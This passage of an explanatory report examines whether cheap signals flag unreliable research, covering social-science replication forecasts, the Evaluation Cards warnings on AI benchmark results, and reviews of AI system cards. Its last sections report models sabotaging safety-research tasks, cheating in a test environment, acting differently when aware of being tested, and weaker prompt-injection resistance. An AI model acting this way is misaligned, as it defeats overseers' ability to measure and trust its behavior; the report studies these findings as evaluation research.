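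Patient-level data would be a better standard, though a careful fabricator can invent those too. The developers of a separate tool for checking such data have tried it on only 13 datasets, some with known problems and some without. Known problems are also probably easier to recognize than undiscovered ones.

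## Predicting which social science findings would replicate

Social scientists can test a published finding by running the study again with new data. This is a more direct reference standard than a retraction or an inspection, but it is slow and expensive. In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began funding Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a program to find out whether cheap scores could predict the results of these repeat studies. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who had the idea, imagined a kind of credit score for science. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated the replications, explains in *SCORE* that the main aim was to produce scores that help people find claims that need more scrutiny.

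The largest direct test of such scores so far involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to marketing. Two teams collected forecasts from people, three teams built automated systems, and other researchers repeated some of the studies to check the predictions.

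### Repeating 164 studies

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They counted a replication as successful if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original, and 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Most replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size, so small samples don't explain most of the failures. However, some replications may have missed real effects that were much smaller than first reported.

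The reference standard is not entirely clear-cut. Thirteen ways of judging replication success, including this one, gave success rates from 29% to 75%. A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in some way that matters. Someone repeating a 2009 study of American voters that used President Obama as an example must choose between using him again and using the current president, and either choice could change the result.

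Selective labels were a smaller problem here than in the FDA's inspections, because nobody picked papers for looking suspicious. Tyner and colleagues started from a random sample of 1,500 papers, but could attempt a replication only when they had the resources and a willing team. Researchers began replications of 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the original sample and 35% of the finished replications, so the results describe psychology better than they do education or political science.

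The replications can also be used to test a signal that is very easy to collect, the paper's field. Economics had the lowest replication rate, at 42.5%, and education the highest, at 63.1%. Flagging every economics paper would give a lift of 0.575 ÷ 0.507, or 1.13. Differences this large between fields could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76), so even that small advantage may not be real. Publication year also had no clear relationship with replication.

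### Human forecasts

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of asking people to forecast whether studies would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, and treated the market price as a forecast. Participants in the markets traded assets whose value depended on whether a study replicated. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. Together the forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues could check them against only 37 replications.

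Each project had several methods for turning people's answers into a forecast, and the median AUC was 0.76 for both projects. Replication Markets' best method was right 76% of the time and its median method 73%. For repliCATS, the figures were 78% and 68%. The Center for Open Science's announcement swaps the 76% and 78%. Accuracy is more informative here than it was for terminated trials, because about half of the findings failed to replicate.

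These figures are imprecise. An accuracy of 76% on 37 claims means 28 correct forecasts, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Choosing the best version after seeing the results also makes each project look more accurate than it was. The New York Times reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications, which would be firmer evidence, but Mody and colleagues give the smaller count.

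If a forecast had a sensitivity and specificity of 76%, flagging the findings predicted to fail would give a lift of 1.5. This is no higher than the lift from some of the weak signals for clinical trials, but lift cannot exceed about 2 when half of all findings fail, because precision cannot exceed 100%. With a base rate of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a lift of 2.6.

However, people who discuss a claim at length are using more than metadata. Their forecasts take far less work than a replication but much more than copying facts from a title page. SCORE's automated systems were supposed to remove most of the forecasters' work.

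### Three automated systems

Synthetic Markets, built at Pennsylvania State University, replaced human traders with software agents. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each claim had 41 features. Some were metadata, such as facts about the authors, the journal and the funding, while others described the statistical evidence or the text. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) explains that the agents bought and sold predictions about each study, and that training kept only the agents that made money.

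MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), used metadata from outside the paper being assessed. Its developers built a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from over 250 million academic papers. ISI's *Scoring Scientific Research* lists networks of co-authors and citations, as well as social media, as sources of metadata. In *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2022) combined this outside information with details from inside each paper, such as sample sizes and effect sizes.

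A+, from the company Two Six Technologies, seems to have relied mainly on the paper's text, including its descriptions of methods, samples and statistical tests, so none of the three systems tested metadata alone. Statistics are a borderline case of metadata because a p-value is easy to copy, but someone must first work out which of a paper's many p-values belongs to its main claim.

In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the three systems failed to distinguish findings that replicated from findings that didn't. The teams had few replication results to learn from, and they designed the systems to predict experts' judgments instead. The systems matched the overall spread of those judgments modestly well. But the experts were wrong at least about a quarter of the time, so a system that copied them imperfectly would repeat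 many of their mistakes and add its own.

Chakravorti and colleagues trained their version of Synthetic Markets on 402 replications and tested it on 30 other claims. When the software agents traded alone, the final prices implied that every claim had a 61% to 76% chance of replicating. The system therefore predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. When human researchers traded alongside the agents, 16 of the market's predictions were correct.

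A triage system can be useful if it ranks claims correctly, even when its yes-or-no answers are worthless. The agents' AUC, calculated from the published prices, was 0.62. Four of the six lowest-priced claims failed to replicate, compared with 13 of all 30. This is a lift of 1.5, but with so few claims it could easily be luck.

Other research suggests that a paper's text contains useful information that metadata misses. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* used 299 psychology and behavioral economics studies that other teams had tried to replicate, and found that adding the text to a large set of metadata improved predictions of which ones replicated. It is less clear what text models learn. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reanalyzed a model trained on the text of 388 replicated studies and found that its scores were related to writing style. It also found duplicate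 papers in the training data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is if copies of a paper end up in both training and testing. Style could still help with triage if careless researchers tended to write differently, but authors can change their style without improving their research.

### A public competition

SCORE's three systems predate today's language models. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited anyone to try the same task using automated methods, including language models. Teams received each article's metadata, the text of the claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They also received the results of hundreds of earlier replications for training. They had to estimate the probability that each new claim would replicate.

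The organizers judged these forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Someone who knows nothing can score exactly 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time, because the error is always 0.5 and 0.5² is 0.25. Picking forecasts at random between 0 and 1 gives about 0.33. The software agents in Synthetic Markets, whose prices were very similar, would have scored 0.249 on their 30 claims.

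The table shows the three rounds of the competition, using each team's best set of forecasts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| All claims that failed | 48% | 45% | 54% |
| Failures in the lowest-rated fifth | – | 67% | 71% |
| Failures in the highest-rated fifth | – | 22% | 39% |
| Lift from flagging the lowest fifth | About 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

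In round 1, every team did better than random numbers but worse than always answering 0.5. The claims that teams rated highest were only four percentage points more likely to replicate than those they rated lowest.

The organizers then released the round 1 outcomes for teams to train on, and the forecasts improved. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. In round 2, a reader who checked only the lowest-rated 26 of the 130 claims would have found about 17 failures, compared with 12 in a random 26. But those 17 are only about 30% of all the failures, and more than a fifth of the highest-rated claims also failed.

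The best automated methods may now be about as good as earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on which attempts are included. The typical team's AUC was still below the human forecasters' 0.76, though the two groups judged different sets of claims. Using each team's best set of forecasts also favors the teams, because they could submit more than one.

Round 3 was harder to interpret. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, but the third used claims from a separate project on health behavior, and six of the 15 teams were new. Only 41 claims had finished replications, so the lowest-rated fifth contained about eight. A different result for one of them would change that group's failure rate by about 12 percentage points, so the fall in lift from 1.5 to 1.3 could easily be due to chance.

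The Center for Open Science thinks poor calibration may explain more of the decline than poor ranking. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims given a 0.7 chance actually replicate. More than half of the claims had replicated in the earlier rounds, and teams may have expected this to continue, when in fact only 46% did. Someone who gave every round 3 claim a 54% chance, roughly the earlier average, would have scored:

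0.46 × (1 − 0.54)² + 0.54 × 0.54² = 0.255

This forecaster would have missed the 0.25 baseline just by assuming that the new field was like the old ones, so a team that missed it could still have ranked the claims fairly well. A reader who has time for eight checks needs only the ranking to choose them. Calibration matters more to someone deciding how many checks to pay for, because that depends on how likely each claim is to fail.

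The organizers want models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone treats automated prediction as a practical solution, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The improvement after round 1 suggests that forecasts depend heavily on examples that have already been checked and are similar to the new cases. Anyone who wanted to score AI evaluations this way would first need many evaluations that someone had already rerun.

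### Shared data and code

In SCORE, one simple fact did correlate with reproducibility, which is different from replicability. Researchers reproduce a finding by running the same analysis on the same data, and replicate it by collecting new data or using a different existing dataset.

Miske and colleagues assessed 600 papers and found available data for 24% of them. They could test 143 papers and approximately reproduced 74% of these. The rate was 91% when the original researchers had shared both data and code, but 38% when the new team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, such as census records. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the gap widened to 77% against 11% when the numbers had to match exactly.

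Flagging the papers with rebuilt data would give a lift of 2.4 (0.62 ÷ 0.26) for failure to reproduce even approximately. That is higher than for any other signal in SCORE's published results, and looking for a link to the data takes only a few minutes.

Part of this relationship comes from the check itself. A team with the original files can rerun the analysis and compare the output. Without those files, the team has to guess how the first researchers cleaned their data, whom they excluded and how they handled missing answers. A wrong guess can produce a different number even if the original result is correct. Registered trials had a similar advantage over unregistered ones, because registration gave reviewers more to read. Careful researchers may also be more willing to share their files, but SCORE's comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

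Selective labels are a more serious problem here than in the replications. Nobody could test most of the 600 papers, and the untested ones were mainly those with no available data, so we don't know how reproducible the least open papers are. The signal may also have changed since 2018, because the share of the sampled journals that require data sharing rose from 27% to 52% by 2025. Where journals require sharing, it no longer shows which researchers chose to be open, although it still makes their results easier to check. Rerunning an analysis is also getting easier now that language models can do some of the work, as *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) showed with 180 studies.

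Reproducing a result doesn't show that it is true. Suppose a researcher surveys 50 students, finds by chance that those who drink tea are happier, and posts the data and code. Anyone can rerun the code and get the same result, but the finding will probably disappear in a new survey. A result based on invented data can be reproduced just as exactly. Similarly, a developer can make an AI evaluation easier to rerun by publishing its test questions and grading code, but the questions may still have little to do with how people use the model.

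### Why the measures were only weakly related

SCORE also tested robustness, meaning whether a result holds when other experts analyze the same data in their own way. At least five analysts reanalyzed each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates were very close to the original.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared reproducibility, robustness and replicability across SCORE's claims. The three pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong, because a paper's chance of getting a robustness test depended partly on whether its result had already reproduced. Still, there is no strong reason to expect the three measures to agree. The tea study would reproduce perfectly and might be robust to many kinds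 of analysis, yet still fail to replicate. A real effect could replicate easily even if the original result couldn't be reproduced because the researcher had lost the code.

Forecasts of replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with the actual results, taking people and machines together, and individual methods ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. For other possible signs of credibility, the median correlation with the three measures was only 0.08, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. These numbers are easier to judge as lifts. If half of all findings fail and a signal flags half of them, then:

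Lift = 1 + correlation

A correlation of 0.23 would therefore give a lift of 1.23. A correlation of 0.08 would give 1.08, the same as the lift from flagging unregistered trials in the Cochrane reviews.

Some of this weakness comes from how replication success is measured. Tyner and colleagues judged the same replications using different methods, and the median correlation between pairs of methods was 0.51, so no signal could agree closely with all of them.

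Ranking fields by reproducibility instead of replication can even reverse their order. Economics had nearly the highest reproducibility rate of any field, at 70%, but the lowest replication rate, while education had the lowest reproducibility rate, at 25%, and the highest replication rate. The samples were small and the differences in replication may be due to chance, but the replications gave no support for using reproducibility to trust economics papers more than those from most other fields, or education papers least.

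## Evaluation Cards: automatic warning signals on published AI results

Researchers could check SCORE's forecasts because they repeated some of the studies. Nobody has done an equivalent check on the automatic warnings that published AI results now carry. In June 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI testing, presented Evaluation Cards, the website that produces these warnings. The accompanying paper, *Evaluation Cards*, covers 101,955 results from 30 organizations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

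The site takes its scores from a shared database and runs no tests of its own. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database, which collects results from papers, testing software and leaderboards (public rankings of models). The coalition chose the signals by reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing 12 people who run evaluations or use the results. The signals therefore reflect what practitioners want to know about a score, much as the FDA's site selection tool reflected expert opinion. They aren't based on a study of which scores turned out to be wrong.

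### The four signals

The reproducibility signal checks whether a result includes the settings someone else would need to rerun the test. The June version requires two fields: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, it also requires the harness (the software that runs the test), the plan and the limits on the run. If any required field is blank, the site flags the result and lists what is missing. The rule doesn't cover the random seed or the hardware, so an unflagged result may still be impossible to reproduce exactly.

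Reporting completeness measures how fully a benchmark is documented. The site checks 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations, and averages them into a score from 0 to 1. A field with several parts can earn partial credit. Every model tested on the same benchmark gets the same score, so this signal cannot separate a careful test from a careless one on that benchmark. Text can also earn credit when it is accurate but leaves out the most important point.

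The provenance signal labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative, and shows whether anyone else has reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. It also attaches risk categories to the benchmark. It produces labels but no score, and it depends on organizations correctly describing their relationship to the developer.

Comparability requires at least two reports of the same model, benchmark and metric. The site calculates:

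Spread = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (metric's maximum − metric's minimum)

The site flags any spread above 0.05. It checks separately for spread between different setups used by the same organization and between different organizations. It applies the same 5% threshold to every metric and makes no allowance for chance.

### From a raw record to a warning

The coalition has published the raw record of a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o by HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. It contains six numbers, the scores on five benchmarks and their average. One of them is 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

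The software first splits the record into six results and marks the average as a summary. It then matches the names to its list, changing "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" to GPT-4o, with the date kept as a variant, and grouping "MMLU-Pro" with the MMLU-Pro results from other organizations. It keeps HELM's name for the metric, "COT correct", which means correct answers when the model reasons in steps. Finally, it checks the settings. The record names the harness but lists its version as "unknown", and it contains no temperature or output limit, so the result gets a reproducibility flag under the June rule. The same is true of 4,975 of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results (98%).

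Someone may have published a setting even if its field in the database is blank. HELM releases detailed records for at least some of its tests, and Batzner and colleagues used such records to rerun several of them. Anyone who copies only the final scores from a leaderboard omits those details.

GPT-5's page had 213 results on 118 benchmarks, and 202 of the results lacked a basic setting. Its MATH-500 scores are an example of the comparability flag. Three organizations had reported scores on this set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 14.2-point spread is nearly three times the flag's threshold. With 500 problems, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points between two scores.

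The coalition thinks a difference in setup is the likely explanation, but the software may instead have combined results from two versions of the benchmark. When the coalition checked samples of 200 names of each type, the software had matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. If these errors were independent and equally common across results, about 66% of results would have all three names right. The true share could be higher, because the most popular benchmarks may be easier to match.

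Wrongly merging two benchmarks can create a false disagreement, while wrongly splitting one benchmark in two can make a result with several reporters appear to have only one. In the paper's example of disagreement on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different sizes.

### Why so many fields are blank

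The 101,955 results cover 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one basic reproducibility field. The output limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

Developers seem to document their results less completely than third parties do. Both the developer and a third party had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields, and the third parties' contained 16.6%. This comparison is fairer than one across the whole database because it uses the same models and benchmarks. But the two groups' results may have reached the database by different routes. A harness log can record the temperature automatically, whereas a table in a company's announcement usually has no column for it. The developer may have given the setting in an appendix that nobody copied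 into the database.

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of the 31 formats in their database included a field. Averaged across formats, temperature was present 23% of the time and the inference platform (the service that ran the model) 27%. But 98% of individual rows lacked the platform, which means that a few large sources with poor records outweigh many smaller ones. Whether a field is missing may therefore depend more on where a result came from than on how carefully someone ran the test.

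The completeness figures have a similar problem. The median benchmark scores 10.7%, equivalent to 3 of the 28 fields. Much of the information for this score comes from separate benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from papers and online documentation, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks on GPT-5's page, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The score therefore mostly reflects whether the coalition's partners have generated a description yet, and a well-documented benchmark without one would score badly.

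### How well the signals could sort results

EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* tells readers to "weight by the signals" when many results have weak documentation. This advice helps only if the signals are at least somewhat related to quality. However, the coalition doesn't present the signals as triage, and its *How the four signals are computed* states that none of them is a grade.

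The table gives the highest lift each flag could have, which is 1 divided by the share of items flagged.

| Flag | Share flagged | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|
| Any basic field missing, June rule | 96.5% of combinations | 1.04 |
| Temperature and output limit both missing | At least 93.0% of combinations | 1.08 |
| No separate benchmark description | 67% of benchmarks | 1.50 |
| Any applicable setup item missing, current rule | 78% of combinations | 1.28 |

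Counting the missing fields would hardly help. The two fields are usually missing together, as the second row shows, so at least 93% of results would tie for the worst grade. Even if 10% of results were flawed and all of them were in this group, the AUC would be no higher than 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The coalition has since changed the reproducibility rule, which now covers eight setup items: decoding settings (such as temperature), reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain kinds of test. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the live site has grown to 134,652 combinations, of which 78% leave at least one applicable item undisclosed. The fall from 96.5% doesn't necessarily mean that reporting has improved, because both the rule and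 the data have changed.

The new rule is more detailed, but it can reward people for disclosing less. If a record doesn't indicate whether a test was agentic, the site skips the requirements for context handling and number of attempts. Someone who mentions the agent's software must therefore disclose two more items to avoid a flag than someone who leaves it out. Counting the missing items still wouldn't separate results very well, because output length is missing for 77% of combinations and decoding settings for 76%, so more than half must lack both.

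### Disagreement between reporters

Disagreement looks more promising because it involves the scores themselves. If two organizations report 60% and 90% for the same model on the same test, the gap needs explaining. But 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the June data had only one reporter. The remaining 900 or so pairs yielded only 181 groups in which several organizations had scores on the same metric. This may be partly because organizations name metrics differently, such as HELM's "COT correct" and another organization's "accuracy".

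Of the 181 groups, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the threshold. The models and benchmarks that several organizations report are not a random sample, so this rate does not apply to AI results in general. For triage, the flag covers very few results. If 10% of the 50,461 combinations were flawed, flagging 94 could catch at most 1.9% of the roughly 5,046 flawed ones. The live site reports divergence between organizations at 21%, and it also flags 475 of the 2,761 groups where it can compare different setups. Even those 2,761 groups are only 2% of the combinations on the site.

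Two different scores for the same model on the same test can both be correct. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, scored 63.7% on a knowledge benchmark with one evaluation harness and 48.8% with another. They also calculated perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for Llama-2-7B, and got 5.47 when they averaged the model's error over tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and 8.79 when they averaged it over words. A reader could explain both differences by checking the setup, without rerunning anything.

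The threshold also makes some disagreements too easy to flag and others too hard. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which changing only the random seed moved scores on mathematics benchmarks by 5 to 15 percentage points, so two careful testers could trigger the flag by chance. Because the rule uses the highest and lowest scores, each additional report can widen the spread but never narrow it, which makes heavily tested models more likely to be flagged.

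When a safety test measures something rare, the site can instead miss large relative differences. Suppose a developer reports that its model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, and an outsider finds 4%. The second rate is eight times as high, but the site would not flag it because the difference is only 3.5 percentage points. A threshold based on the sample size and the ratio between the rates would be more useful.

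Agreement between published scores is also weaker evidence than it appears, since two organizations may publish the same number when only one of them ran the test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download, and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the comparison models under one setup.

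### No one has checked the flags against the truth

Evaluation Cards has no reference standard, because the EvalEval Coalition counted blanks and disagreements but did not rerun a sample of flagged and unflagged results to see which were wrong more often. The sensitivity, specificity and precision of all four signals are therefore unknown, and the lifts in the table are upper limits, so the real values may be much lower. The coalition also tells companies in *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* that most gaps are easy to close, so a company could improve its signals for publicity without improving its tests.

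Batzner and colleagues came closest to a check when they reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia model contained empty answers, which scored zero. In the new run, the model gave answers and scored low, but above zero. On another benchmark, the official and new runs used different examples despite following the same recipe, because the order of rows in the data had changed.

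These are real faults, and Batzner and colleagues found them by comparing answers, not by looking for blank settings. They could do this only because HELM had released its recipes and individual answers. A result without that information is much harder to rerun, which creates the same selective labels problem as in SCORE's reproductions. One way around this would be to rerun a random sample of flagged results, each with several plausible settings, and check whether the published score falls within the range of the new scores.

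### What 0.8% of safety results means

In the June data, 0.8% of safety benchmark results came from the developer alone, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for agentic ones. At face value, the low share for safety is reassuring, since it suggests that outsiders have tested nearly everything to do with safety.

But the figure describes public benchmarks that anyone can run. A single outside service can add a large number of results by running many models through many tests. The live site lists 311 benchmarks from aiXamine, an independent safety-testing platform. A developer's private test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon may never enter the database, because outsiders don't have the questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the coalition's guide shows 12 results from Anthropic and 27 from third parties, although a system card normally reports far more than 12.

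The figure therefore doesn't mean that outsiders have checked 99.2% of the safety claims in system cards. An outsider's result on one safety benchmark also doesn't corroborate a developer's result on another. The EvalEval Coalition warns in *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety.

### Benchmark properties tested against an outcome

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did compare easily recorded properties with a measured outcome. They recorded 14 properties of 60 benchmarks and looked for those associated with saturation, which occurs when the best models score so similarly that the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. For each benchmark, they took the scores of the top five models and calculated:

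R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected random error. By their cut-off of 0.7, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturation rate was 42.9% for benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. Flagging the oldest group would give a lift of 1.13 (0.545 ÷ 0.483).

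The relationship with size is partly built into the index, because the standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. Akhtar and colleagues reduced this effect by using the square root of the number of questions in the formula, but it is still large. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the index is 0.93 for a benchmark with 100 questions, which counts as saturated, and 0.47 for one with 10,000, which does not. When Akhtar and colleagues removed test size from the formula, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 23% remained in the same one of five saturation categories.

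Other properties seemed to predict saturation only until age was considered. Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were nearly 21 months older, and people had had more time to find their faults. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

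Saturation is not necessarily a flaw, since the models may really have mastered the task. Once several models have scores, it is easy to calculate, so there is little need to predict it from metadata. The predictors would be more useful to someone designing a new benchmark or deciding whether an old one is worth running again.

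## What close readers found in system cards, and whether metadata pointed to it

Several people have read individual system cards closely and published the weaknesses they found, but nobody has rerun the tests in a random sample of cards. The published reviews are a poor substitute for a reference standard, because reviewers mostly choose the newest models from the best-known companies and write about whatever looks wrong. Still, for each weakness they found, we can ask whether metadata would have pointed to it.

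### Simula's review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Anthropic published a system card on June 9, 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is only for vetted partners. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a review by a Norwegian research institute, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed the documentation and did not test the models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested them when the reviewers published, because the company had shut both models down to comply with a US export-control order.

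Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results even in normal times. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public service doesn't offer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) criticizes developers in general for the same problem and calls the result "partial transparency without scientific reproducibility". It also gives a counterexample, an evaluation in which Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that the test could be repeated exactly.

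Some results rely on private software or private questions, a weakness that a clerk could record as metadata. But Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, so this flag would cover nearly every card. Its lift would be close to 1, so it wouldn't help readers choose which card to read first.

The reviewers were more worried about safety regressions, where the new model did worse than its predecessors. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its own behavior. Simula also reports that the model was worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material it reads) and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed these results in the card, but Simula thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring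 headline.

That criticism fits some of the regressions better than others. Anthropic openly mentions the self-harm regressions in the card's executive summary. On attacks against the model when it works as an agent, the summary puts Mythos 5 between two of its predecessors on some tests. That makes it worse than one and better than the other, so Anthropic and Simula may both be right. The sevenfold increase is a stronger example, because the summary leaves it out. The summary describes only favorable results from the two outside testers it names, METR and the security company Gray Swan. The increase could still be small in absolute terms, for instance from 1% of tasks to 7%.

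Finding the omission required comparing the summary with the detailed sections. The card is 319 pages long, and even Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, says in *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card* that at some point he has to skip things. A simple rule might have narrowed the search by flagging any outside tester named in the table of contents but missing from the summary. In this card, it would have flagged AISI and one other group, Andon Labs. But such a rule is easy to invent once the answer is known, so it would need testing on other cards.

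Simula also criticized a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic had described the safeguard in the card, so readers could find it there. Two days after publication, Anthropic replaced it with one that passes the request to a different Claude model. The log of corrections at the front of the card records this change and is an easy source of metadata.

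Another entry in the log, from June 25, changes the summary's rating of overall alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions) from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was the rating the earlier summary had given by mistake. A text search for the two phrases could have caught the original mismatch. The number of corrections is a doubtful signal, though, since a company that checks its card after publication will have more of them.

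### Weaknesses in earlier and later cards

Some of the gaps were easier to see in 2025. In Anthropic's system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and the previous model scored 21%. METR had already obtained 51% from that previous model. The setups were not directly comparable, but a 30-point difference between testers makes a three-point difference between models hard to interpret. It also suggests that Anthropic had not drawn out everything its model could do. OpenAI concluded that its o3 model did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, although o3 matched or beat experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

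A reader with no knowledge of biology could have recorded the missing threshold, and perhaps the thin description of how testers drew out the model's abilities. The 2026 weaknesses tend to concern how developers summarize a result or what a test failed to cover, and less often involve missing information.

METR's work on Mythos 5 is an example of the first kind. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion, which is true but leaves out that METR could not establish an upper limit.

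The "third-party" label can also leave out a lot about how an evaluation was done. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) based its observations, dated September 23, on an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training was complete. METR states all of this metadata openly, but someone who recorded only that a third party was involved would miss most of it.

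Two writers on the online forum LessWrong examined a harder problem in the 5.2 models, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the internal states of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the system card's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. A form with a space for results under alternative test conditions would have exposed part of that gap.

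An outsider measured such an effect directly in Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Being told about a test is also different from guessing. But if a similar effect occurred in a developer's tests, the published cheating rate could be far too low, and every metadata field could still look normal.

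### Faults that needed inside access

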